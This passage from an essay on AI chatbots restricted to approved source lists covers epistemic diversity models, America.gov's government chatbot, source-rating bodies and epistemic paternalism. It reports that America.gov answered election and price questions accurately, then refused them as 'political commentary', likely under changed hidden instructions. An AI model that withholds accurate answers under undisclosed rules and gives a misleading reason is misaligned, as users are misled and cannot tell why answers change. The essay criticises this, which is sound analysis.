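In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer looked for bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found none. Most researchers then gave up on the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren didn't revive the idea until the 1980s, and it turned out to be right. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this history in "The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity" (2010) to introduce a model of how scientists can abandon a true theory too soon.

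In Zollman's model, each scientist chooses between an established treatment with a known success rate and a new one whose success rate is uncertain. They test whichever treatment they think is better, share the results with their contacts, and adjust their beliefs. If everyone comes to believe the new treatment is worse, nobody tests it again, so no further evidence can correct them. Zollman found that groups in which everyone saw everyone's results agreed faster but settled on the worse treatment more often than groups in which each scientist heard from only a few others.

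As a simplified example, suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 55%. Ten doctors each try the new one on ten patients and drop it if fewer than half recover. If they pool their 100 results, there is about a 13% chance that fewer than 50 patients recover and all ten doctors drop the better treatment. If each doctor relies only on their own patients, each has about a 26% chance of dropping it, but the chance that all ten do so is less than one in 500,000. Someone will almost certainly keep testing it and can convince the others later.

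Zollman's model supports the case against a single approved source, which gives everyone the same verdict at the same time. But it doesn't support letting every system read everything, because ten open chatbots that read the same web and reach the same conclusion resemble the group in the model that pools its results. The protection in the model comes from differences between people, and several restricted systems with different source lists could also create those differences.

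Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) showed that the effect in this model appears mainly when there are few scientists, their samples are small and the two options are hard to tell apart. The model also assumes people who produce evidence, which most chatbot users don't. Morawska's group continued to study airborne spread whatever the WHO told the public. A restricted chatbot would discourage research only if scientists, or the people who fund them, used it to decide which ideas were worth testing.

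### Shared errors and lock-in

Individually sensible choices can also produce shared mistakes. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modeled this in "Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare" (2021) with two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, so each firm does better by choosing it, whatever the other firm does. Yet the two firms can end up with worse hires on average than if both had used their evaluators. After one firm hires the algorithm's first choice, the other gets the second choice from the same flawed ranking, whereas a separate evaluator would have given it an independent opinion.

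The loss in this model arises because the firms compete for candidates. Chatbots don't compete for facts, but the lesson about incentives still applies to their developers. Each developer can reasonably pick the authority with the best record, but if they all do, a user who checks one chatbot against another will find them agreeing even when the authority is wrong. Restriction is only one cause of such agreement. "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

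Qiu and colleagues described how a shared error might become permanent in "The Lock-in Hypothesis" (2025). A model learns what people believe from their writing and repeats it to users. Users become more confident and write more text that agrees with it, and the next model learns from that text. In the researchers' mathematical model, a group can become certain of a falsehood if the people and the AI give enough weight to each other's statements, because each side treats the other's repetition as new evidence. In real ChatGPT conversations, the researchers found that the variety of ideas fell after some new versions came out. That fits the hypothesis, but ChatGPT's users and their reasons for using it were also changing.

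An allowlist could weaken this loop by keeping AI-written pages out of the search results, provided the approved bodies do their own research. If those bodies use the same chatbots to draft their guidance, the allowlist could strengthen the loop, because a chatbot would then cite an approved page for a claim that another chatbot had supplied.

### Do authorities err less often than their critics?

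Supporters of restriction can object that these cases are unrepresentative. People remember the scientists who were right about aerosols and forget those who claimed in the same months that the virus was harmless or that bleach could cure it. Someone who always sided with the WHO's critics in 2020 would have believed far more falsehoods than someone who always sided with the WHO. Mill's argument that a rejected view may be true doesn't imply that rejected views are often true.

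This is a good reason to give authorities more weight than their critics, but the realistic alternative to a chatbot that relies only on authorities is one that also reads their best-qualified critics, not one that believes every critic. In the WHO and CDC cases, those critics included national academies, medical societies and researchers who had conducted the relevant studies, and they were easy to distinguish from people recommending bleach.

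The CDC case also shows that an authority's accuracy depends on its people and procedures, which can change. For decades the CDC rightly rejected outside sceptics' claim that vaccines cause autism. Then one of those sceptics took charge of the department that oversees the CDC, dismissed every member of the CDC's vaccine advisory board and appointed replacements, including prominent sceptics. If an allowlist approves a source by its web address, new management keeps the approval that its predecessors' accuracy earned. The list's maintainers could instead approve a source on condition that an independent panel reviews its advice, and suspend the source if that review ends.

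### Relying on several authorities

A curated list can include several authorities. A system whose list included the WHO, the National Academies and the main medical journals could have reported a dispute about aerosols in April 2020, and one whose list included the WHO, the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics could have reported a dispute about vaccines within a day of the CDC's change. Using several authorities preserves disagreement and still excludes propaganda sites, which makes it the most convincing defence of restriction against the cases above. OpenAI's sample list for health questions already includes the WHO and PubMed alongside the CDC.

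The defence works only if the bodies judge the evidence separately. Suppose three bodies are each wrong on 5% of questions. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on about one question in 8,000. If two of them repeat the first body's answer on half of all questions, all three will be wrong together on about one question in 40. Smaller health ministries often copy the WHO's advice instead of repeating its work. The CDC, the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health have separate websites but answer to the same US health secretary. To judge independence, a developer would have to check who appoints each body's experts and whether the body reviews the studies itself.

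The dispute over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory is a harder test. In early 2020 leading journals published letters and articles that dismissed a laboratory origin, and an AI system limited to scientific and medical bodies would have found little on the other side. The official statement that left open the possibility of an accident came from an intelligence office, which few people would think to put on a list of scientific sources. A varied list therefore needs different kinds of bodies as well as several of the same kind.

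The model must also report a disagreement when it finds one. If it follows the majority, the extra sources make no difference until most of the approved bodies change their positions. But if it gives every body equal space, the CDC's new page makes a discredited claim look like the view of a third of the experts. The model can avoid both mistakes only by examining each body's reasons, which requires access to the underlying research. WHO's *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025) is 50 pages long. A model that can read it, along with the Danish study and the CDC's own study from 2013, can work out what the CDC left out. It could not do that from three position statements.

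## Who draws up the list and who can change it

Whoever draws up a list of approved sources influences the answers an AI system gives, and anyone who can change the list, or the pages on it, can change those answers. The US government's chatbot is a recent example, because one administration controls its instructions, its sources and much of what those sources publish.

### America.gov's first two days

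President Donald Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. The White House's National Design Studio built the site, and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs it. The site uses two language models, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the site draws on about 29,000 government websites and links to the official pages behind each answer.

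Some of those answers immediately contradicted Trump. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) reports that when Associated Press reporters asked about the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won, the chatbot replied that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome. The chatbot also told them that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice and that recent warming comes largely from human emissions.

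The chatbot then began to refuse. Associated Press reporters encountered the first refusals while Trump was still speaking at the launch, although accounts such as The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) often date the change to the next day. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) and *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) recorded further reversals.

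| When | Question | Response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, at first | Did fraud decide the 2020 election? | Official sources do not show that it did | ABC News |
| 29 September, during Trump's speech | The 2020 election again | Refused as a "political question" | ABC News |
| 29 September, morning | Have grocery prices come down a lot? | No, with official price data | Legum |
| 29 September, afternoon | The same | Refused | Legum |
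| 29 September, evening | Questions of this kind | Answered again | Legum |
| 30 September, morning | Who won in 2020? | Refused for some users, "Biden" for others | Lotz |
| 30 September | Was inflation under Biden the worst ever? | No, with official price data | The Straits Times |
| 30 September, late afternoon | Who won in 2020? | Biden | Lotz |

### Which answers came from a rule

The chatbot's contradictions of Trump came from its sources. It cited the Bureau of Labor Statistics when it disputed his claim about grocery prices. When Legum asked about Trump's claim that the country required "72 jabs" for children, the chatbot explained that the CDC issues guidance to doctors and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections.

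The refusals almost certainly came from an answer rule. Federal records of the 2020 election did not change between the morning and the afternoon, and the chatbot told Lotz, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." One of Lotz's colleagues also got different responses to "Who won the 2020 election?" and to a question about what federal sources say about who won. A missing document would affect both wordings, while a rule applies only when the model treats a question as covered by it.

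It is less clear whether anyone changed the rule. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that on launch day the site already described itself as politically neutral and said it gave no campaign or party information. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that a borderline "too political" question might get an answer on one try and a refusal on the next, purely by chance. Gemini and Grok might also differ in which questions they refuse. The site may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours, so a user can receive a reply that the system would no longer generate. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed that chance could be the cause but said the rules might also be steering answers towards what the president wants.

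Chance is a good explanation for two people getting different answers at the same moment, but a weaker one for what the Associated Press and Legum saw on launch day, when the chatbot stopped answering questions it had answered hours earlier. This looks more like someone tightening the instructions and later loosening them. The refusal to discuss grocery prices also suggests tighter instructions, since food prices are neither campaign nor party information. But the reporters asked each question only a few times, so nobody knows how often the chatbot would have refused before the apparent change.

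A better test would be to ask the chatbot the same 20 questions every hour, in two wordings and from several places. If refusals rose on all of them at once, a new instruction would be the likely cause. GSA could settle the matter much faster by publishing the instructions with the date of each change. It did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the instructions, and the White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated" to provide accurate information.

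### The pages are harder to change than the rule

An administration that dislikes an answer can also remove the source from the list or have the agency rewrite the page. Both take more effort than editing a prompt, and rewriting one page may not change the answer. In December 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency removed references to fossil fuels from a web page on the causes of climate change. Nine months later America.gov still attributed recent warming mainly to burning fossil fuels, citing federal climate-science pages. It also called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, a year after Trump ordered officials to use the name Department of War.

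A government list of 29,000 sites can preserve some disagreement within the government. But the agencies' leaders answer to the president. Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, hours after the bureau published weak job figures. The bureau's price data still contradicted him a year later, so the administration had not gained control of every number. The dismissal did show the staff that publishing unwelcome numbers could get someone fired.

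The administration has changed more pages on health than on any other topic. Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked America.gov 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics, and reported that it got some right and some wrong. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026), Gounder points out that the site promises "simple answers only from official government sources" and that its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

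Autism is the hardest of these topics for a system with that promise. The chatbot could repeat the CDC's page on vaccines and autism, which the health department defended as "gold standard, evidence-based science" in Axios' *CDC changes website to promote debunked vaccines-autism link* (2025). That would mislead the parent who asked, even if no rule dictated the chatbot's answer. The chatbot could do better if its 29,000 sites include PubMed, which is run by the federal National Library of Medicine and has summaries of the studies that the CDC omits. Official sources therefore include both the best and the worst federal sources on this question, and the answer depends on which one the software retrieves.

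Under the Information Quality Act of 2000, people affected by inaccurate information from a US federal agency can formally ask the agency to correct it, and someone has used this procedure to challenge the CDC's claims about autism. But the department that published the claims also decides on the request.

The choice of sources will matter more from early 2027, when the administration plans to let people use America.gov to enroll in Medicare or apply for a passport. People who come for those services may well ask it other questions.

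### Four other list-makers

Other organisations also decide which sources people and AI systems rely on. They differ in how much they publish and in what an excluded source can do about it.

| Who draws up the list | Who makes the decisions | Published standard | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese regulators | Officials under Communist Party leadership | Rules with numerical limits | No independent body |
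| Wikipedia's editors | Volunteers, by open discussion | Policies, grades and past discussions | Other volunteers |
| NewsGuard | The company's staff | Nine weighted criteria | NewsGuard itself |
| AI companies that license news | Their own negotiators | None for choosing partners | Nobody |

**Chinese regulators** restrict sources at every stage where a developer can. Since August 2023, China's rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to train on lawfully obtained data. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical standard for choosing that data. A developer must assess a source before collecting text from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The committee's list of 31 risks begins with content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist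 system. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

The 5% limit applies to the whole source. If 600 of a news site's 10,000 articles fall under the political headings, the developer would have to leave out the other 9,400 too, including its reports on football and flood warnings. Yet a site that prints government scripts passes, and such text can make a model's answers more favourable to the government. The committee also asks developers to use varied sources and to combine Chinese and foreign text, but a varied corpus without sites critical of the government will still lean in its favour.

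The standard includes tests of the model's answers. A developer must keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The regulators therefore want a chatbot to discuss politics in an approved way rather than avoid the subject.

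China also publishes an allowlist. In October 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, named 1,358 outlets whose news other websites may republish. It dropped Caixin, a business publication known for investigative reporting. The regulator drew up the list for news sites and apps a year before ChatGPT appeared, but a Chinese company building a news assistant has an obvious reason to start from it.

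Anyone could compare the two lists and see that Caixin had been removed. Outsiders can therefore audit this list, but their audits have no effect because the regulator answers to the party whose critics it excludes.

Wikipedia's editors have the most open process. In a list of "perennial sources", they grade outlets that have come up repeatedly in arguments over what an article may cite. The grades run from "generally reliable" through "no consensus" and "generally unreliable" to "deprecated", which means editors should almost never use the source. In 2017 the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, became one of the first outlets to be deprecated.

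Any editor can start a discussion about a grade, and another volunteer who took no part in it then judges which side had the better arguments. The list links to those discussions, so a reader can see why a source has its grade. Editors can also give a source different grades for different subjects. They have rated Fox News as generally reliable on most topics but generally unreliable on politics and science. MIRAGE's trust table could not make that distinction because it has only one score per web address.

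Chatbots such as Claude rely heavily on Wikipedia, so the grades reach many people who never open the site, which gives people more reason to dispute the list. In October 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, complained to the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, that editors rate left-leaning outlets above conservative ones. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, wants it to stop blacklisting sources altogether.

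Critics reasonably object that a few dozen volunteers, whom nobody elected or checked for expertise, may decide a grade that affects millions of readers. An organised group could also join a discussion in large numbers. But every comment and edit stays on the public record, and the editors publish the grades, so critics can cite specific ones. People who suspect that a chatbot's search tool favours left-leaning outlets have no published grades to cite.

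### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

NewsGuard publishes its criteria but charges for access to many of its ratings. Its staff score a news site out of 100 on nine criteria. The one with the most weight, worth 22 points, is that the site doesn't repeatedly publish false or egregiously misleading content. Others cover corrections, headlines and whether the site discloses its owner. NewsGuard rates a site that scores 60 or more as credible, in some cases with exceptions.

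NewsGuard publishes the weights of its nine criteria, so anyone can find their weaknesses. A site that fails only the criterion on false content scores 78, so an allowlist with a cut-off of 60 could admit a site that regularly publishes falsehoods. A developer who based an allowlist on these ratings would need a separate rule for that criterion.

NewsGuard asks a site for comment before publishing a poor rating and revises the rating if the site improves. But a site that disputes its rating can appeal only to NewsGuard.

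NewsGuard's critics in government object to its influence on advertising. Some advertisers use its ratings to avoid certain sites, and conservative outlets say this costs them money because NewsGuard is biased against them. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, demanded documents from NewsGuard while investigating possible advertising boycotts. Later that year the FTC approved a merger between the advertising companies Omnicom and Interpublic, on conditions that kept the merged company from using ratings like NewsGuard's to decide where to run ads. Newsmax, a conservative outlet that NewsGuard rates poorly, had asked the FTC to widen those conditions.

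In February 2026 NewsGuard sued the FTC, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its opinions, which the First Amendment protects. The FTC argues that competing advertisers may not agree to boycott a publisher. That argument is reasonable against advertisers who collude, but much weaker against one company that publishes its opinion of a website and lets customers decide what to do with it.

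The dispute complicates the case for having private organizations draw up the lists. NewsGuard is independent of the government, but the government could put pressure on it through its customers. An AI company that used NewsGuard's ratings to choose sources might face the same pressure, and could avoid it by secretly building its own similar ranking.

### What licensing deals do to citations

AI companies already have something like a list in their contracts with publishers. OpenAI has licensed material from the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the *Financial Times*, *The Guardian* and News Corp, among others. *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported that the News Corp deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. A publisher can also ask AI companies not to crawl its site, which removes it from the answers of any company that complies.

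For a report published in January 2026, the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, put 100 questions about the news to four AI tools and analysed more than 2,500 links in the answers. ChatGPT cited *The Guardian* in nearly six out of ten answers but never cited the BBC, Britain's most widely used news source, which blocks OpenAI's crawlers. It cited *The Telegraph*, the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun* in fewer than 4% of its answers.

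The licence may explain some of this, but a search tool would find more of *The Guardian* in any case, because its site is free to read and *The Telegraph*'s isn't. The BBC was absent for reasons unrelated to anyone's view of its reliability. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a British political dispute got a left-leaning selection of newspapers, though as far as anyone knows, no one at OpenAI had chosen it for that reason.

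Licensing deals don't guarantee accurate citations either, as researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism found in March 2025. They gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the source, and the tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries wrongly. Those tools are now old, but a developer that has paid for an archive still has reason to cite it, whether or not it is the best source on the question.

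### Pressure on developers that names no sources

A government can also influence answers without drawing up a list, by setting conditions on what it buys. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

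The order doesn't approve or ban any sources, but its examples of ideology, including critical race theory and "transgenderism", all come from one side of American politics. A vendor that loses its contract for breaking the terms may also have to pay to take the system out of service.

The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Vendors must supply documents such as a summary of how they built and tested the model, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. In February 2026 the General Services Administration drafted a contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for its officials to include whenever they buy AI.

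Lawfare welcomes the aim of neutral, nonpartisan systems but objects that language models have "no mechanism" to determine whether something is factual, and that their answers vary at random. This objection is overstated when a model can look up a good source, as it can for grocery prices, but it is right about contested questions. Someone has to decide whether an answer on vaccines or on crime by immigrants was truthful, and under these contracts that person works for the administration.

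A vendor that wants to keep its contracts might therefore adjust the model in advance, by giving more weight to sources that officials like or making it decline certain topics. Nobody outside the company would see the adjustment. There is little public evidence that this has happened, and America.gov's first answers suggest that the order had not made Gemini or Grok agree with the president.

The part about disclosure is more promising, because the order rewards openness if a company can comply by showing what it told the model to do. GSA could apply the same standard to itself. It runs America.gov, whose chatbot won't say who won an election or show its instructions, so it doesn't meet either principle very well.

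### Can outsiders detect a change?

Critics of lists conclude from cases like these that any list will attract people who want to control it. The more AI systems rely on one list, the more a government or company gains by controlling it. These critics would rather have many AI systems that choose their sources in different ways.

Supporters of published lists reply that an open system has preferences too, and that hidden preferences are easier to capture because nobody notices. Changes to a published list are easier to detect. If a developer removes a newspaper from a published allowlist, a reader can find out in a minute by comparing two versions. Suppose the developer instead lowers the newspaper's weight in a hidden ranking, and the share of answers citing it falls from 12% to 8%. An auditor would need about 880 answers from before the change and 880 from after it to have an 80% chance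 of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level.

Even then, the auditor wouldn't know why the sources had changed, since an open system's sources can change within days for trivial reasons, as the Icelandic service's did. Someone accused of hiding a newspaper could plausibly blame a software update.

The supporters are right that publication makes changes easier to detect, but detection helps only if someone can act on it. Readers could see that China's regulator had dropped Caixin but could do nothing about it, whereas Wikipedia's critics can reopen a discussion. Publication also gives a hostile government a specific target, as NewsGuard found. Keeping the list secret would be a poor remedy, because a government can also press a company in private, and then nobody else learns of it.

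America.gov doesn't clearly support either side's argument. Its answers changed while its published promise to use only official sources stayed the same. The most likely cause was an instruction or a model's judgment that outsiders could not inspect. Even when a source list is entirely public, users may learn little from it about why they got a particular answer.

### What an accountable list would need

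An operator should publish its sources and answer rules, and keep a dated record of changes to both. Independent auditors also need access to the running system, because a published prompt may be incomplete, as Grok's was. If publishing a rule would help people evade it, as with a rule against planted pages, the operator could show it only to the auditors.

The chatbot should also tell users whether its sources don't cover a question or it has been told not to answer. America.gov's reference to "political commentary" obscured the fact that its sources did cover the election. If it had said it was told not to answer, users would have known that the answer existed and that they could find it elsewhere.

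Each source should be listed with the reason for its approval and the subjects that approval covers, as in Wikipedia's grade for Fox News. The approval should end when the reason no longer holds.

Appeals are harder to arrange. NewsGuard and the US health department both judge complaints about their own work, so an accountable list needs a separate panel that must answer complaints by a deadline and publish its reasons. The people the answers are about should not appoint the panel. For a government chatbot, several bodies, such as courts, universities and professional associations, should probably choose the members, who would serve fixed terms and could not be dismissed by any single official. The panel could still be wrong, or share the assumptions of the institutions that chose it, so someone outside it should regularly put the same questions to the chatbot and to an unrestricted system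 and publish the differences.

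## Whether restricting sources is justified paternalism

Even an accountable list of sources can wrong its users. Its operator may choose good sources and answer every complaint, but still decide what other adults can read without their consent. Doing this for the users' own good is epistemic paternalism. Whether a restriction is paternalistic depends more on how people come to be subject to it than on how good the list is.

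### Three conditions

Ordinary paternalism restricts people's actions to benefit them, as a seat belt law does. Epistemic paternalism restricts their inquiry instead. Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, uses the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's standard definition, under which a practice is epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, does so without consulting them, and is meant at least partly to make them better informed.

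According to Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, a practice meets the second condition if the person interfering acts regardless of what the others want, even if they would have agreed to it. The third condition concerns the purpose of the interference, so an operator who restricts sources to correct people's beliefs but ends up misleading them is still being paternalistic, though unjustifiably.

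A restriction can also be worse than paternalistic. A government that removes a newspaper to protect itself isn't trying to improve anyone's beliefs, so it can't defend the removal as being for the user's own good. Other restrictions protect third parties, such as the filter that O'Brien and colleagues used to keep weapons-related biology out of a model. Many restrictions have mixed aims. Bullock points out that courts withhold evidence from juries partly to improve the jurors' judgment and partly to do justice.

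### What courts keep from juries

The jury was also Goldman's main example in "Epistemic Paternalism: Communication Control in Law and Society" (1991), the paper that began this debate. Under Carnap's principle, people should use all the relevant evidence they have. Goldman considered a parallel principle, that anyone who controls what others see should give them all the relevant evidence that can be provided with almost no effort or expense. Courts break this rule when judges keep hearsay, evidence of past crimes and character testimony from jurors, who might give them too much weight. Goldman thought the judges were right to do so.

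Withholding evidence can help when someone would misjudge it. Suppose the other evidence in a trial puts the probability of guilt at 67%, and learning of an earlier conviction should raise it to 75%. A juror who overreacts to the conviction raises it to 95% instead. The juror's estimate is 8 percentage points too low without the conviction but 20 points too high with it, and the juror may then vote to convict. Good's proof doesn't cover this case because the juror misjudges the evidence.

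Goldman did not treat this as a general licence to control information. Bernal and Axtell (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, note that he had serious concerns about the controller's power, the scope of the control and citizens' rights. He also required good grounds for thinking that the controller is an expert.

A chatbot's user is in a different position from a juror. Jurors know that the judge may withhold evidence, and Bernal and Axtell say they consent to this when they accept the role, although many countries compel people to serve. Lawyers for both sides can argue about what the judge excludes. A trial also concerns one main question. As Joshi observes in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* (2025), a juror's mistaken belief about something else matters little by comparison, and jurors can look up whatever they like afterwards. A general chatbot answers questions on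 every subject, and the restriction on its sources has no end date.

### What would justify interference

Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) argues in *Epistemic Paternalism* that people's overconfidence makes some interference necessary. Most of us can see why other people should take advice or use reasoning aids, but we tend not to see why we should. If so, an optional list of good sources will mostly help chatbot users who already doubt their own judgment.

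Ahlstrom-Vij's defence has two conditions. The burden-of-proof condition requires evidence that everyone affected is highly likely to benefit, compared with the relevant alternatives. The alignment condition requires that other considerations, such as moral and political ones, either support the interference or don't count against it.

The first condition is hard to meet for a service with many users. Going by the Icelandic study, limiting the system to the archive would lose about four right answers for every wrong one it prevented, and the people who needed those right answers would not benefit. Limiting answers about medical devices to a list of medical journals and regulators is more likely to meet the condition, since hardly any patient gains from a manufacturer's fake study. Even then, the operator must show that the restriction works better than labeling the study as the manufacturer's.

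The alignment condition is hardest to meet in politics, where control over sources also gives the controller power over a public debate. Croce notes that Ahlstrom-Vij doesn't treat this condition as strictly necessary, because a strong case for improving people's beliefs could outweigh a weak objection. But in politics the objection is strong, because the controller can shape what voters read.

Croce also disputes Goldman's focus on expertise. In Croce's example, an eminent but absent-minded mathematician tells a student to work through a solved problem to understand it. A week later the mathematician stops by and blurts out the answer. The mathematician's expertise did not include noticing what the student needed. Similarly, a toxicologist can say which fluoride studies are sound without knowing what parents ask or what they have already read.

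Bullock questions whether improving people's beliefs can justify interfering with them. If better beliefs matter because they improve people's lives, the same reasoning supports keeping people ignorant whenever ignorance is better for them. For example, telling patients about a drug's side effects can produce those effects, so if users' health is the reason for restricting a health chatbot's sources, it can also be a reason to leave out true information. Bullock finds it implausible that better beliefs ever justify interfering with a competent adult if they matter only for their own sake.

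The second half of this dilemma seems too strong when applied to very small interferences that prevent serious mistakes. The first half is a good reason to distrust an operator who justifies a list of sources by "user safety" without saying whether the list might also exclude accurate information.

### How correcting one belief can distort another

Joshi's objection, which does not depend on autonomy, is that withholding evidence may protect one belief and damage another. Joshi calls this an epistemic spillover. It can happen because the meaning of a piece of evidence depends on what else a person knows. In Joshi's example, Mustard hides a clue from Peacock so that Peacock won't suspect the wrong person of murder. Peacock reaches the right conclusion about the murder but misses an insurance fraud that the clue would have exposed.

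The same could happen with a voting chatbot. Suppose a county mails 100,000 ballots, and a printing error leaves one school board candidate off 300 of them. The chatbot's operator excludes the local newspaper's report, fearing that people will take it as proof of a rigged election. The election is honest, so excluding the report protects a true belief.

Now suppose the candidate's name is missing from one user's ballot. Candidates sometimes withdraw, and the user thinks there is a 1% chance that this one did. Before looking at the ballot, the user has heard nothing about an error and puts the chance of a misprint at one in 100,000. The table shows how likely the user should think a misprint is, depending on what they know.

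| What the user knows | Chance that the ballot is misprinted |
|---|---|
| The name is missing | 0.1% |
| The county misprinted 300 ballots | 0.3% |
| Both | 23% |

Suppose a candidate's name is missing from a user's ballot, and a chatbot restricted to curated sources withholds a report that some ballots were misprinted. Neither the missing name nor the report alone would give the user much reason to act, but together they would justify calling the county. Without the report, the user assumes that the candidate withdrew and votes on a faulty ballot.

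A careful operator might have thought of those 300 voters, but foreseeing every such combination for millions of users, each with their own circumstances, is much harder. Joshi argues that a paternalist needs to know both which subjects the evidence bears on and what the other person already believes. People are poor judges of others' political beliefs. Joshi cites research showing that partisans overestimate how extreme their opponents are, and that the most politically active people are especially likely to.

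A further difficulty is that experts know narrow fields, while policy questions span several. A climate scientist who withholds a finding to protect a true belief about warming may distort people's views on the economic cost of reducing emissions. To prevent this, the scientist would have to judge economic questions outside their expertise.

Joshi acknowledges that spillovers can also be beneficial, but replies that people usually interpret new evidence well enough that taking it away should do harm on balance. The person who withholds it also bears some responsibility for what follows. This reply works for real evidence, such as the newspaper's report or the National Toxicology Program's review, but not for planted falsehoods, which can mislead people about several subjects at once. The objection is therefore strongest against lists that exclude honest but inconvenient sources and hardly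 applies to a blocklist of propaganda sites.

Joshi recommends the philosopher Endre Begby's alternative, which is to tell people about the misleading evidence and explain that the experts have already taken it into account. The voting chatbot could report the 300 misprints, explain that they don't indicate fraud, and tell anyone whose name is missing to call the county.

### If every system selects

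Supporters of restriction can reply that every chatbot selects what to tell a user, even with access to the whole web, so if selection were wrong in itself, giving any answer would be wrong.

Bernal and Axtell describe Fabien Medvecky's view that people interfere with one another's beliefs all the time and need to. Medvecky thinks we should be suspicious when people communicate without considering how it affects their audience.

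The reply is right about selection, but interference involves more than selection. Joshi says that summarising a study doesn't interfere with anyone's inquiry, because readers can still look for the rest. Researchers do interfere if they know the evidence supports two claims but publish only one to steer the public towards a conclusion, and the public has no access to the other. Joshi suggests that, to avoid paternalism, they should give a representative summary and keep the omitted claim reasonably accessible. Joshi admits that this line is vague, and is unsure about a claim that researchers disclose only in footnote 38.

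A follow-up question can help show whether a chatbot's omission is a summary or interference. Suppose a short answer about fluoride leaves out the toxicology program's review. If the parent asks whether any official body disagrees and the chatbot then finds the review, the first answer was only a summary. If an allowlist prevents the chatbot from finding it, the omission is much closer to interference. But many parents won't know to ask, so the first answer also has to represent the evidence fairly.

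### Five designs

The table applies the three conditions to five kinds of restriction.

| Design | Interferes with inquiry? | Without consultation? | Aims to improve beliefs? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled specialist tool | No, if users have other tools | No, they chose it | Yes | Not paternalism |
| Public service with a stated remit | Only if people can't easily avoid it | Usually | Usually | Acceptable while alternatives exist |
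| General assistant with an undisclosed list | Yes | Yes | Depends on the operator | Rarely justified |
| Filtered training corpus | Yes, if it removes evidence that users need | Yes | Depends on the filter | Justified only if narrow and search is available |
| Restriction the user can switch off | Very little, if the switch is visible | Only if it is on by default | Usually | Acceptable |

A labelled specialist tool, such as OpenEvidence, isn't paternalistic towards a doctor who picks it because it relies on medical literature. But the label has to be accurate, because a doctor who doesn't know that a major journal is missing hasn't agreed to do without it. It can also be paternalistic for a hospital to make the tool compulsory. Croce gives the example of a health department that requires prediction models because clinicians overestimate their own abilities. A hospital that imposed OpenEvidence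 for that reason would be acting paternalistically, though patient safety might separately justify the requirement.

**A public service with a stated remit** tells its visitors what it covers but doesn't usually consult them about it. That matters little while they can easily look elsewhere. If Iceland's EU service says that it answers from its own archive, and admits when the archive has no answer, its visitors lose nothing they had before. It matters more if people have to use the service for something else, as they may with America.gov once it handles passports. A stated remit also doesn't excuse restrictions it leaves out, such as a rule against answering certain questions.

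**A general assistant with an undisclosed source list** is the clearest case of interference. Its users have no reason to think anything is missing, so they have no reason to look elsewhere. All three conditions for paternalism hold if the operator wants to improve users' beliefs. Restricting sources to please a government or an advertiser isn't paternalism, and is even harder to defend.

Keeping such a list secret will seldom meet the burden-of-proof condition, because the operator could use the same list and tell users about it. To meet the condition, secrecy would have to leave users better informed than disclosure would. Even if publishing the details would help people plant false pages, the operator could still say that a filter exists. Disclosure would make the assistant similar to the public service with a stated remit, unless every other assistant used the same list. In that case,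 users would know about the restriction but have no unrestricted assistant to switch to.

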